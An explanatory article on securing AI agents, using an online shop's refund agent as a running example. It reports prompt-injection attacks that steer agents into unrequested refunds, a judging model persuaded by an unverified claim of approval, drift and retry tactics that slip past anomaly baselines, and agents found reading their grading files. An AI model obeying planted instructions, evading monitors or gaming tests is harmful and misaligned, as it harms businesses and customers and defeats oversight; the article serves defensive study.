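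*Trident* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, without any added defence, resisted every AgentDojo attack. On a new benchmark, where planted instructions resemble the work the user asked for, 12.9 percent of attacks on the same model succeeded. Task permissions therefore remain useful, because models that have learned to ignore familiar injections can still follow a new kind. Nobody knows how much protection these permissions add for the newest models.

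### When the data decides the task

Some requests do not contain enough information to set permissions in advance. If a supervisor tells the agent to deal with the courier's email about damaged parcels, the agent has to read the email to learn which orders need refunds. But if the email determines the permissions, whoever wrote it can choose who gets a refund.

*Trident* divides the work among three language models. As in Kim and colleagues' split agent, one plans the tool calls without reading untrusted text and a second reads it, here with no tools at all. The third writes the permissions, and sees only the user's request, the tool definitions, any amendments the user has asked for and an administrator's policy. Software checks every output from all three. The permissions come in layers:

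| Layer | Who writes it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Root policy | The administrator, before the agent goes into use | Only the administrator |
| Task ceiling | The policy-writing model, from the user's request | Nobody during the task |
| Task policy | The same model, within the ceiling | The user, by confirming an amendment that stays within the root policy |

The ceiling covers everything the task might need, and the task policy covers what the agent may do now. Templates connect the two. A template is a rule with a blank that software fills in later from a trusted record. *Trident* uses the running example of a caterer's invoice sent by email. The template permits one payment of up to $5,000 to an account listed in the company's own supplier records. If an attacker plants a different account number in the email, the payment fails because that number did not come from the records.

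The shop could use a template to permit one refund on any order that its own delivery records list as damaged. The agent would use the courier's email to find which orders to check, but only the shop's records could make a refund possible. Another template could permit the agent to read any order listed as a replacement in the record of order 1182, which would fix the wrong refusal in the earlier example without giving the agent access to other orders.

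If a call goes beyond the task policy or the ceiling but stays within the root policy, Trident asks the user for one-time approval of that exact call. It doesn't ask if nothing untrusted influenced the call. A user who expects more such calls can request an amendment, which the policy-writing model drafts and the software checks before the user confirms it. Trident rejects any call outside the root policy without asking the user. In the shop, the user who approves calls should be a member of staff, because a customer would approve her own refund.

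Untrusted text still influences the plan, because the planning model receives answers to questions about it. Trident limits the answers to fixed options and counts the information in each. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice among three suppliers uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the budget is $\beta$ bits for answers and $\sigma$ bits for signals that a call succeeded or failed, an attacker can steer the run into at most $2^{\beta+\sigma}$ different courses.

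The paper gives a computer-checked proof of this limit and of the rule that every call the agent carries out satisfies the root policy. The limit is loose in practice. A typical run in the tests used at least 24 bits, enough to distinguish about 17 million courses of action, and a single bit can select a harmful action if the policy permits it. The permissions and the reviewer therefore provide most of the protection.

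The new benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them untrusted text decides part of the plan. The table gives results for the two models the researchers ran with every defence. CaMeL writes its whole program before it reads any data. FIDES hides untrusted values from the planning model and, in this version, asks the user to approve calls that break its policy.

| | Tasks completed under attack, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed under attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4.1 | Attacks that succeeded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
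|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 36.6% | 75.2% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 64.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but was nearly useless for this kind of work. FIDES completed more tasks than Trident with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in 90 percent of its runs with that model, its planner read text derived from an untrusted source, and after that only the reviewer could stop an injection from causing a harmful call.

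These attack rates apply when the user approves every request. If the user rejects every request that shows the attacker's call, no attack on Trident succeeds. Real users fall between these two cases. Trident asked for approval about once per attacked run, and more than nine in ten requests were for harmless calls, so people would soon get used to approving them.

Trident performs worst when which actions the agent should take depends on the text it reads. On the 18 tasks like this, it completed between 22 and 41 percent of attacked runs, depending on the model. These tasks also accounted for 148 of the 175 attacks that succeeded when every request was approved, because the attacker's instruction looks like any other instruction in the text. In the shop, a line asking for a refund on order 1204 looks the same whether the courier or an attacker wrote it. If the shop keeps delivery records,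 a template that checks them can tell a real damage report from an invented one.

Trident cost $0.10 to $0.24 per run on this benchmark, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent. Trident's runs took an average of 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is too slow and expensive for a simple question about a delivery date. The shop could use this kind of system for emails from outside companies and keep a few ready-made permission sets for common requests.

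### Rules that a model interprets

Google Cloud offers semantic governance policies for questions of meaning, which code cannot settle. These policies are plain-English rules that a language model interprets while the agent runs. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway sends the model the rules, the conversation and the list of tools. The model decides whether the call obeys the rules and fits what the user asked for. If the call fails either test, the gateway removes it and gives the agent the reason.

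A company can turn off the comparison with the user's request. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) warn that this reduces protection against prompt injection.

The shop could enter a clause of its written policy almost unchanged: refund only orders that arrive damaged or late, or that never arrive. If a customer writes that her kettle works but she dislikes the colour, the judging model can block a £38 refund even though it satisfies every fixed rule. It can also block an email to the customer's own address that promises £500 in compensation. It cannot tell whether a customer who reports a crack is lying.

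A judging model can also accept a user's claim as proof of approval. In an example from Google Cloud, a marketing agent may not launch a campaign without a manager's approval, and the model blocks the first attempt. The user then writes that a named vice-president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the model allows the launch, though the example shows no check with the vice-president. A customer of the shop could write that the manager had agreed to a £380 refund. The shop's Dogwood rule would block that refund, because it accepts only the recorded answer from the `approve_refund` tool.

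Google Cloud advises companies to write exact limits and avoid words such as "reasonable" and "expensive", which a model interprets less well. Ordinary code can already enforce exact limits with certainty, so the judging model is most dependable on rules that do not need it. It is less dependable on questions of meaning, which fixed rules cannot settle.

Its verdicts can also vary between identical requests. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked five models whether recorded agent runs complied with a written safety policy. When they repeated the same question at temperature zero, between 0.7 and 6.8 percent of paired verdicts differed, depending on the model. For GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable of the five, the share was 6.3 percent.

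The researchers also reworded the policy, and three people checked that each new version had the same meaning. With one model, moving the exceptions to the front changed a further 9.1 percent of verdicts. Rewording made no additional difference to GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts. All five models responded to changes in the policy's meaning, and under a more lenient version, almost every verdict that changed went from "unsafe" to "safe".

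These figures do not transfer directly to a gateway. Weng and colleagues tested verdicts on whole runs, not single calls, and did not test Google's product. Half the runs they took from their main benchmark were ambiguous cases, compared with about a tenth of the whole benchmark, so an organization with mostly clear cases might see less variation. Splitting each decision into smaller questions may also reduce variation. A system that did this in *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of contract review, gave the same answer all ten times for 97.0 percent of decisions.

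Even a low error rate matters if people can ask again. Suppose the judging model has a 5 percent chance of wrongly allowing a refund at each attempt, independent of the others. A customer who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting the refund. A Cedar rule would refuse all 20 attempts, so the shop should also use a fixed rule to cap the number of attempts.

### Combining the checks

Fixed rules should take precedence on anything they can express, such as amounts, recipients and identity, because their results do not vary. Task permissions remove access that the standing rules must leave open, but they also block some legitimate work. A judging model can assess reasons and wording, but its verdicts are sometimes wrong or inconsistent. Google Cloud presents its policies as an addition to fixed access controls rather than a replacement.

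The shop can limit the damage from a wrong verdict by deciding what each model may do. A judging model that can only refuse calls never makes the agent less safe than the fixed rules alone. A model that releases blocked calls, like Shavit's guardian, can let an attack through, so it should release only calls that the standing policy allows.

For order 1182, the combination would let the agent read order 1190 because it belongs to the same customer. The guardian can allow the agent to search for a recall notice, but only on sites on the shop's approved list. Fixed rules check the refund against the price and the £50 limit, and the judging model checks whether anybody in the conversation has reported damage. If it finds no report, the refund goes to a member of staff. The email can go only to the address on file, and the judging model checks it for promises that the shop has not made.

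Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a dry-run mode that works like AgentCore's log-only mode. Before relying on the judging model, the shop could run a set of test conversations in this mode several times and count how often the verdicts on the same call differ. If the verdicts under a rule often differ, the shop should reword the rule or leave those decisions to staff.

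## What "normal" can mean for an agent

A rule can stop a harmful action only if someone anticipated it. Anomaly detection can catch some of the actions nobody anticipated, but it depends on what counts as normal. For an agent, a normal action can be one that was frequent in the past, is permitted by the policy, is needed for the present task, or is typical of similar agents. An action often meets some of these definitions but not others.

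Suppose a customer asks when her toaster will arrive, and the shop's agent refunds her £45. The agent pays refunds of that size every day, the policy permits them, and other shops' agents pay them too. But nobody asked for a refund, so this one is abnormal for the task. Other actions give other combinations:

| Action | Frequent? | Permitted? | Needed for the task? | Typical of similar agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
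| Refunds £45 during a question about delivery | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Searches a safety regulator's site for the first time, on the day of a heater recall | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads all of a customer's past orders to answer a question about one | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The gateway already checks whether an action is permitted, and permissions written for each task approximate what the task needs. Baselines mostly measure how often an agent does something, and they can also measure how closely it resembles other agents if the company has those agents' records. An action can be frequent, or common among similar agents, and still be unacceptable. If the agent in the last row has read whole order histories since its first day, a baseline built from its own past will never flag that behavior.

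### From user profiles to programs and back

In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published the model that many later intrusion-detection systems follow. Her system keeps a profile of each user's past activity, compares every new audit record with the matching profile, updates the profile and reports anomalies. She proposed statistics that engineers still use, including averages with standard deviations, combinations of several measures, and the probability that one event follows another.

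In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) applied the idea to programs instead of users. They drew on the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. They defined a program's "self" by its system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. Their method records which calls follow each call within the next few positions, and counts any combination not in that record as a mismatch. They ran 112 varied test messages through the mail program sendmail and recorded over 1.5 million system calls, yet their database had only about 1,500 entries. When they compared other programs with it, between 5 and 32 percent of the combinations were mismatches.

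The method worked because Forrest and colleagues chose privileged system programs, which do a limited range of things in a fairly stable way. They warned that too much variety in normal behaviour would make anomalies impossible to detect. They also expected each database to fit only one software version and configuration.

This method is hard to apply to an agent's tool calls. Suppose the baseline contains only the four-call kettle run, and the method looks three positions ahead. If the next run adds a harmless web search after the lookup, six of its nine pairs of calls are missing from the baseline. The mismatch rate is 67 percent, twice what an entirely different program produced in the 1996 tests. The shop can add the new run to the baseline so that the search no longer counts as a mismatch. But five tools and three positions allow only 75 possible entries, and a few weeks of varied conversations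 might fill most of them, after which almost nothing would look abnormal.

Commercial products went back to profiling people, under the name user and entity behaviour analytics. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) describes a typical baseline, which covers a user's most recent 14 days. The baseline counts the applications the user logged in to, the network addresses and devices the logins came from, and the types of request, and it records the share of logins that succeeded. This kind of profile suits people because, as TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* points out, most employees work predictable hours, from familiar places, with the same few applications.

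All these systems rely on a sample of past behaviour to cover most future legitimate behaviour. This is less reliable for agents because a new message can lead to a new sequence of calls, and a supplier can change the model overnight. How much less reliable depends on what the baseline measures.

### Counts, novelties, transitions and distances

The simplest baseline counts something, such as tool calls per session, and stores the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely the counts spread around the mean. A new count $x$ then gets a z-score:

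$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the shop's agent makes 6 calls per session on average, with a standard deviation of 3. One customer asks about several late parcels, and the agent makes 14 calls, so the session scores (14 − 6)/3, or 2.7. In another session, the agent looks up a customer, reads an order and searches the web, where it finds a planted instruction. It then pays a refund that nobody requested and emails a confirmation. This session has 5 calls and scores −0.3. An alarm set at 2.5 would flag only the harmless session. Raising the threshold to 3 would remove the false alarm, but no threshold would single out the harmful session, because its length is close to the average.

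A second baseline records which values have occurred at all and raises an alarm at the first use of a new one. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a system that does this for 16 kinds of activity, including a program's first connection to an outside destination, alongside z-scores for volumes. Whether such an alarm is useful depends on how often harmless activity produces something new. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough answer:

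$$P(\text{next value is new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of observations and $N_1$ is the number of values that have appeared exactly once. If the shop's agent has sent 10,000 emails and 7,000 of the addresses appeared only once, about 70 percent of its next emails will go to new addresses, since shops keep getting new customers. If it has also made 10,000 web searches and only 5 of the sites it opened appeared once, a new site should turn up about once in 2,000 searches. An alarm for new sites is therefore practical, but an alarm for new email addresses would go off too often to be useful. The shop should instead record whether the address matches the one in the customer's file, which has only two possible values.

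Transition probabilities describe how likely one tool is to follow another. If $n_a$ is the number of times the agent used tool $a$, and $n_{ab}$ the number of times $b$ came directly after it, a common estimate is:

$$\hat P(b \mid a) = \frac{n_{ab}+1}{n_a+6}$$

The 6 is the number of possible next events (the five tools and the end of the run), and the 1 keeps an event that has not happened yet from getting a probability of zero. Suppose `read_order` followed 799 of 994 lookups and `issue_refund` followed none. The estimates are 0.8 and 0.001, so a refund straight after a lookup would stand out, but the planted instruction would not, because the agent often checks for a recall and then pays. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a coarser version, which scores a run by the share of its transitions that never occurred in trusted runs,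 plus the rate at which a tool follows itself.

The Mahalanobis distance combines several measures and takes account of how they normally vary together:

$$D = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)}$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ holds the new session's measurements, $\boldsymbol\mu$ holds the means, and the covariance matrix $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ describes how much each measure varies and how the measures vary together. Suppose sessions average 3 orders read and 3 emails sent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 because customers with more orders need more replies. A session with 5 orders and 5 emails has a distance of 2.1. A session with 1 order and 5 emails has a distance of 6.3. Each count is 2 away from its mean in both sessions, but the second distance is larger because sessions with few orders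 usually have few emails.

This extra sensitivity requires more data, because with 16 measures the matrix has 136 distinct entries to estimate. The formula also assumes that normal sessions cluster around a single centre, which fits poorly for an agent that answers delivery questions in three calls and settles refunds in eight.

### Variety and the amount of evidence

More variety in normal behaviour means that each call gives less evidence of an attack. To measure this, let $p(x)$ be the probability of a call of type $x$ in normal use, and $q(x)$ its probability when an attacker is steering the agent. The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ shows how much more likely the call is under attack. Multiplying the ratios of successive calls, or adding their logarithms, gives the total evidence. If the calls are independent, an attack produces on average this much per call:

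$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Cyber Dynamics I* (2026) uses it and a symmetric variant to measure how much a period of network traffic differs from harmless traffic.

Suppose email makes up 20 percent of the agent's normal calls and 30 percent of its calls under attack. The average evidence per call is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8), or about 0.028. Evidence of 1,000 to 1 requires a total of ln 1,000, or 6.9, so the detector needs about 245 calls. At 6 calls per session, the attack would last about 40 sessions before it was detected. If email made up only 2 percent of normal calls, 12 calls would be enough.

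A rare feature can give the same evidence in a single call. If an address appears in 0.1 percent of normal calls but in every attack, a call to it is 1,000 times more likely during an attack than in normal use. The shop will rarely know an attacker's address in advance, so the feature has to be a category, such as addresses not on any customer's file. Such categories help because an attacker who wants the data has to send it somewhere they can read it, whatever route the agent takes.

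*Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse* (Helman and Liepins, 1993) proves a general version of this limit. It models legitimate use and misuse as two random processes and shows that the difference between their distributions limits any detector's accuracy. If an attacker can achieve their goal with calls that exactly follow the normal pattern, a detector can catch them only by measuring something other than those calls. The analysis assumes that both processes stay the same over time, which an update to the agent's model can violate.

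### What to measure

Destinations, classes of data, privileges and spending are therefore better material for a baseline than the path the agent takes:

| Feature | What the shop could measure | How it varies in harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations | Sites opened, and attempts to email an address not on file | Little |
| Data classes | Customers per session, and first use of a sensitive field | Little |
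| Privileges | Refused calls, and first use of a tool for a kind of request | Little, unless a rule has changed |
| Spending | Refunds per customer, refund as a share of the price, and model cost | Moderately, with seasonal peaks |
| Step count | Calls per session | Widely, with the customer's problem |
| Order | Which tool follows which | Moderately on one task, widely across all tasks |
| Wording | Text of replies and search queries | Almost without limit |

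In the 1,140 traces that Yagubyan collected, fewer than 5 percent of final answers matched word for word across repeated runs of the same task. Tool order was much steadier. Five of the six models averaged 1.6 to 2.2 different tool sequences over ten runs of a task, and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 3.3. Tool order can therefore support a baseline for a single kind of task, but a baseline averaged across everything customers ask is far looser.

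The resources an agent uses also identify its task fairly well. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) recorded the commands that a programming agent ran, the files it used and the internet hosts it contacted. They ran each of 77 tasks three times with each of three models. In 92.2 percent of comparisons, a set of runs of one task was more alike than a set that included a run of another task. They recorded system calls and network traffic from outside the agent, so the baseline also included what a script did after the agent started it. The shop's agent has no shell, so its gateway can supply much of the same information.

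Salesforce, a business-software company, reached a similar view from experience. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026) describes how the company monitors agents that its customers build. The system uses only records of what the agents do, not the customers' prompts. According to a published summary of the work, useful features included the number of database calls, the share of the available data that a session read, and how rarely agents access a particular field. A score for the complexity of database queries failed. The team had expected attackers to write complicated queries, but the agents write the queries themselves, so the score mostly reflected each agent's design.

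A tool's name can also be a poor guide to what the tool does. One set of detector features in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) looks for words such as "send" or "delete" in tool names to identify tools that change something. Judged against labels from an AI assistant, 95.7 percent of the tools it picked out did change something, but it found only 44 percent of the tools that do. An organisation that has a list of its tools and their effects can use that list instead.

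The baseline should complement the gateway. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests tracking a customer-support agent's outbound email volume and its access across customers' records. In the shop, the gateway already blocks lookups of any customer but the one in the conversation, so the count of completed lookups of other customers will always be zero. Attempts are still worth counting because a refused lookup, though it does no damage, is rare in harmless use and may be the first sign that something is steering the agent.

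### A draft standard and official advice

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for such baselines and is one of the few attempts to specify what an agent's baseline should contain. The minimum record covers the rate of events, the mix of event types, the number of different tools, the cost per task, the agent's working schedule, its peer group and how concentrated its payments are. The document is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, but it has no formal standing there and its expiry date was 17 October 2026.

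A standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each recipient's share of the money:

$$H=\sum_i s_i^2$$

If sixty customers each receive a £30 refund in a day, $H$ is about 0.017. If another customer then persuades the agent to pay her forty refunds of £45, each an ordinary amount, she receives half of the day's money and $H$ rises to an unusually high 0.25.

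Sharif's example is much easier to detect. An online shop's agent normally makes payments of around $40, sends 95 percent of them through one payment network, and generates 8 events per minute. A prompt injection makes it attempt $5,000 payments to a new recipient through another network, with 15 events in 30 seconds. The recipient, network, rate and mix of events all differ from the baseline. A fixed limit on the amount would have stopped the first payment, so this attack is a weak argument for having a baseline, and the forty small refunds are a better one.

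AEBA scores each event between 0 and 1, combining the rate, the type of event, the choice of tool and agreement with the peer group. The software maker chooses the weights. A score of 1 stands for the largest deviation in the baseline period, so one extreme event during that period lowers the score of every later anomaly. Two companies that follow the draft exactly could therefore give the same refund very different scores.

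Government advice is less detailed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend anomaly detection with "rules or behavioural baselines", but do not specify a learning period, features or a threshold. They also recommend checking for goal drift by comparing an agent's active objectives with approved "baseline specifications" before it acts. These specifications describe what the organisation has approved rather than what usually happens, so an organisation that adopts a month of recorded behaviour as its specification also approves any bad practices it contains. The agencies also warn that a detector tuned to normal behaviour may miss someone using a real agent's stolen credentials until something clearly abnormal appears.

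### Whose behaviour to compare

A baseline can describe one agent, one type of task, one user or one model version. A narrower unit varies less but provides less data. Suppose 40 percent of the shop's sessions are delivery questions, with a mean of 3 calls and a standard deviation of 1, and the rest are refund requests, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. Combined, they have roughly the mean of 6 and standard deviation of 3 used earlier. If the harmful 5-call session began as a delivery question, its score rises from −0.3 to 2 when the shop compares it only with other delivery questions. More importantly, it includes a refund, which is common across all sessions but very rare in delivery questions.

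Software should assign the task type from the customer's request, before the agent reads any outside content. If it assigned the type from the agent's calls, it would classify the session as a refund session because of the refund, and the refund would no longer count as an anomaly.

Baselines for individual customers are of little use to the shop, since most people write once or twice a year. They are more useful for an office assistant that serves the same employee every day. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* also describes baselines for categories of user, such as marketing and finance staff, because people in different roles use systems differently. The shop could have a separate baseline for trade customers, who often return several items at once.

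Salesforce combines baselines for the user, the agent and the customer organisation. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a reference page on the method, says a deviation from all three is nearly impossible by chance. That would be true only if the three were independent. If a shopper who is moving house asks to redirect all her orders, the request is harmless but may be unusual for her, the agent and the shop.

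Short runs also make it difficult to model an agent's normal behaviour. According to *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, AgentDojo's runs of three to five calls are too short for this. The study therefore joined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls and gave each of twelve simulated users a characteristic mix of tasks. The detector starts scoring only at the 20th event, so even in these longer sessions it was active for only 61 percent of events. It would never start in the shop, where each session has 6 calls. The shop would have to join many customers' sessions, and could then detect a change in the agent but not easily tell which conversation caused it.

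An agent can also be compared with similar agents. In AEBA, a recognised authority signs each peer group's membership list, so that an agent cannot claim to belong to a group with looser norms. This comparison is a good check on a single agent that somebody has tampered with, but it is less useful against a fault that the peers share. If the shop's agents for Britain, France and Germany all use the same model, and an update makes it too generous with refunds, all three will change together and none will differ from the group.

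### Learning, poisoning and updates

Most recommended learning periods last two to four weeks. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* suggests collecting data for that long, and the Salesforce team tells analysts to expect noise for about a new agent's first 14 days. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* notes that no published study has established the best length for different kinds of agent.

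The number of observations matters more than the number of days. If something has not happened in $n$ independent calls, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95 percent confidence. To show that an event makes up less than 0.1 percent of normal calls, the shop needs about 3,000 calls without it, or 500 conversations. That takes half a day at 1,000 conversations a day, but 50 days for a market trader who has ten a day. High volume doesn't make up for missing seasons, because two busy weeks in October don't show what returns look like after Christmas.

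AWS advises against a baseline fixed at launch because normal behaviour changes. It recommends rolling updates, weekly for agents still under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. But a rolling baseline gradually comes to treat any persistent behaviour as normal. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes how statistical baselines can lose sensitivity when bad behaviour persists.

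An attacker can exploit this by moving slowly. Suppose refunds average £1,000 a day with a standard deviation of £150, and fraud increases the daily total by another £20 each day. A z-score against the previous 14 days would settle at about 0.9, because the baseline's mean rises with the refunds. After 90 days, the shop would be paying £2,800 a day, which is still below its limit of £3,000, and the trend alone would not have triggered an alarm. That total is 12 standard deviations above the original average.

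Sharif's remedy is to keep a 24-hour baseline and a 90-day baseline and treat a large difference between them as a warning. The comparison matters more than the longer window. If the 90-day baseline also rolls forward, day 90 of the fraud scores only 1.7 against it, because the growing refunds have raised both its mean and its spread. It is safer to freeze one reference period that staff have reviewed and change it only by a recorded decision. The shop would then have to explain the Christmas peak each year, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

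None of this helps if the agent behaved badly from the beginning. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* builds its transition baseline only from trusted successful runs, 64 of the 660 in the collection. But success is weak evidence of good behaviour. Among tasks on which all three runs passed their tests, Bühler and colleagues found activity unrelated to the task in 18 percent of cases, and in 7 percent the agent had read the files used to grade it. A baseline built on those runs would treat reading the grading files as normal. Staff therefore need to examine a sample of the learning data to see how the agent reached the right result.

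Updates to the model, instructions or tools can suddenly make an old baseline wrong. In Yagubyan's tests, the similarity of tool sequences between runs averaged 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B, so a change of model can alter how variable an agent is as well as what it usually does. AEBA requires a signed record of every deployment and treats a sudden shift from the baseline without one as a sign of tampering. If a supplier changes the model without notice, the shop will see the same shift with no deployment record, and should investigate.

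The shop can keep part of its baseline after an update. A new model may make more tool calls or make them in a different order, so the shop should measure those figures afresh. It should keep the list of sites the agent needs and the usual refund amount, because these depend mainly on the business. If the new version departs from them, somebody should find out why before accepting the new behaviour as normal. The shop could also run a few hundred recorded requests through the new version in a test system to get a first baseline before customers use it. Until that baseline has proved reliable, the shop has to rely more on refund limits and approvals.

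### Regular or too changeable?

The Salesforce team considers agents easier to profile than people because companies build each agent's logic for a particular purpose, which makes its behaviour more constrained. More than 12,000 agents are active on the Salesforce platform every day, and the team reports fewer false alarms from agent baselines than from user baselines alone. In TechRadar, Findlay Whitelaw of the security company Exabeam stresses that agents are hard to profile. An agent may legitimately work at 3 a.m., contact dozens of services within seconds and choose its own way through a task, and its baseline can change at any time. Whitelaw still recommends a baseline for each agent, but Exabeam has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells behavioural analytics.

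The two views mostly describe different agents and different measurements. A refund agent with five tools, fixed permissions and a stable model has less freedom than an employee, and what it reads and where it sends data should be quite regular. A general office assistant that runs commands and takes on any request has no small set of normal destinations. Even for the refund agent, one feature can be regular while another varies. In Yagubyan's tests, the similarity of tool sequences averaged 0.91 for scheduling tasks and 0.79 for vague ones, but the wording of answers almost never repeated.

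A company can check which description fits its own agent before it buys a detector. It builds a baseline from two weeks of reviewed activity, then counts how many sessions in the next two weeks of harmless activity depart from it on each feature. New websites are worth an alarm if they appear in 1 session in 500, but tool sequences vary too much for an alarm if 1 session in 4 contains a new one. If every useful feature varies as much as the tool sequences, the company should rely on fixed rules and task permissions.

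## How well anomaly detection works on agents

An anomaly detector can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999, and it applies equally to agents.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 sessions a day in the weeks before Christmas, and one of them is harmful. The detector has a true positive rate of 90 percent, so it flags nine in ten harmful sessions, and a false positive rate of 5 percent, so it also flags one in twenty harmless ones. That makes about 500 false alarms a day. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, depends on both rates and on the share of sessions that are harmful, $\pi$:

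$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

With $\pi$ = 0.0001, the precision is 0.18 percent, or one real alarm in 556. Other detectors would give these results:

| True positive rate | False positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 500 | 1 in 556 |
| 100% | 5% | 500 | 1 in 501 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 1 in 12 |
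| 90% | 0.01% | 1 | About 1 in 2 |

Cutting false positives greatly improves precision, while catching every attack barely improves it. If each alarm takes three minutes to check, 500 alarms take 25 hours of staff time and 10 take half an hour.

A larger share of alarms is real when attacks come in bursts. If 50 sessions in one day read the same poisoned web page, the first detector flags 45 of them, and one alarm in 12 is real. False alarms affect more sessions when a detector judges each tool call separately. With six calls per session and a 5 percent false positive rate on each, 1 − 0.95⁶ or about 26 percent of harmless sessions contain a false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. A published false positive rate is therefore hard for a buyer to interpret without knowing whether it applies to calls or sessions.

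The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose by 685 percent between February and June 2026, and that 94.1 percent were noise and 5.8 percent genuine risks. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI agents rank first in companies' plans for spending on behavioural security, although many teams struggle to establish what normal agent activity is.

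### Profiles built from tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds profiles from the tool calls that pass through a gateway, so it doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning. It handles variation by sorting tools into levels, and tools on the same level may come in any order. In the shop, the agent sometimes emails the customer before refunding her, so `issue_refund` and `send_email` would share a level. The system would then split the kettle run into two units, lookup → order → refund and lookup → order → email.

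A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs. A new run raises an alarm if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or if the model finds a familiar unit under the wrong conditions.

The researchers tested TraceAegis on two agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that files purchasing requests. For each, they generated 1,300 normal traces and constructed 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had calls in an order that the profile did not contain. The rest had a familiar order but the wrong content, such as a patient with back pain sent to psychiatry. With the two best language models, TraceAegis caught 93 to 97 percent of the abnormal traces. The published scores imply that it also flagged 3 to 8 percent of the normal ones, which would mean roughly 330 to 770 false alarms among the shop's 10,000 sessions.

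When runs were not split into units, the share of correct verdicts on the clinic agent fell from 94.7 to 42.0 percent with one model and from 96.5 to 70.8 percent with another, because the summarised conditions for different kinds of visit got mixed up.

TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that a technology company's own testers built for an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a planted configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. Liu and colleagues give no false positive rate for this test.

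All these agents follow a largely fixed workflow, which makes steps in the wrong order easy to spot. On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 with a familiar order, depending on the model. The shop's agent has no fixed workflow, so harmless runs would keep producing new units.

The clinic test also had an advantage that the shop lacks. The clinic agent passes the patient's symptoms to a tool, so they appear in the gateway's records. A shop customer's complaint stays in the conversation, and `issue_refund` receives only an order and an amount. A profile built from those records could not distinguish refunds the customer requested from those she didn't. The shop could make the tool require a reason, but the model would write it, and a prompt injection could dictate what it writes.

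Bad training data is also a risk, because new traces can add relationships to the profile but cannot remove any. If one harmful run gets into the training data, its pattern counts as normal until someone rebuilds the profile.

### A model trained on altered traces

A detector can also learn from examples of bad runs, if there are enough of them. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such examples from expert traces of 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated household work. They changed one step in each trace, for instance by inserting a wrong tool call, a loop or a false belief, and had a language model write the rest of the run. This produced 31,742 abnormal traces, each paired with its original. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide whether a trace was abnormal and to identify the first faulty step.

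| | Precision | Abnormal traces caught | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 79.1% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 53.8% |

The precision looks high because half of the test traces were abnormal. If both detection figures describe the abnormal traces, TrajAD also flagged about 17 percent of the normal ones. At that rate, it would flag about 1,700 of the shop's normal sessions each day.

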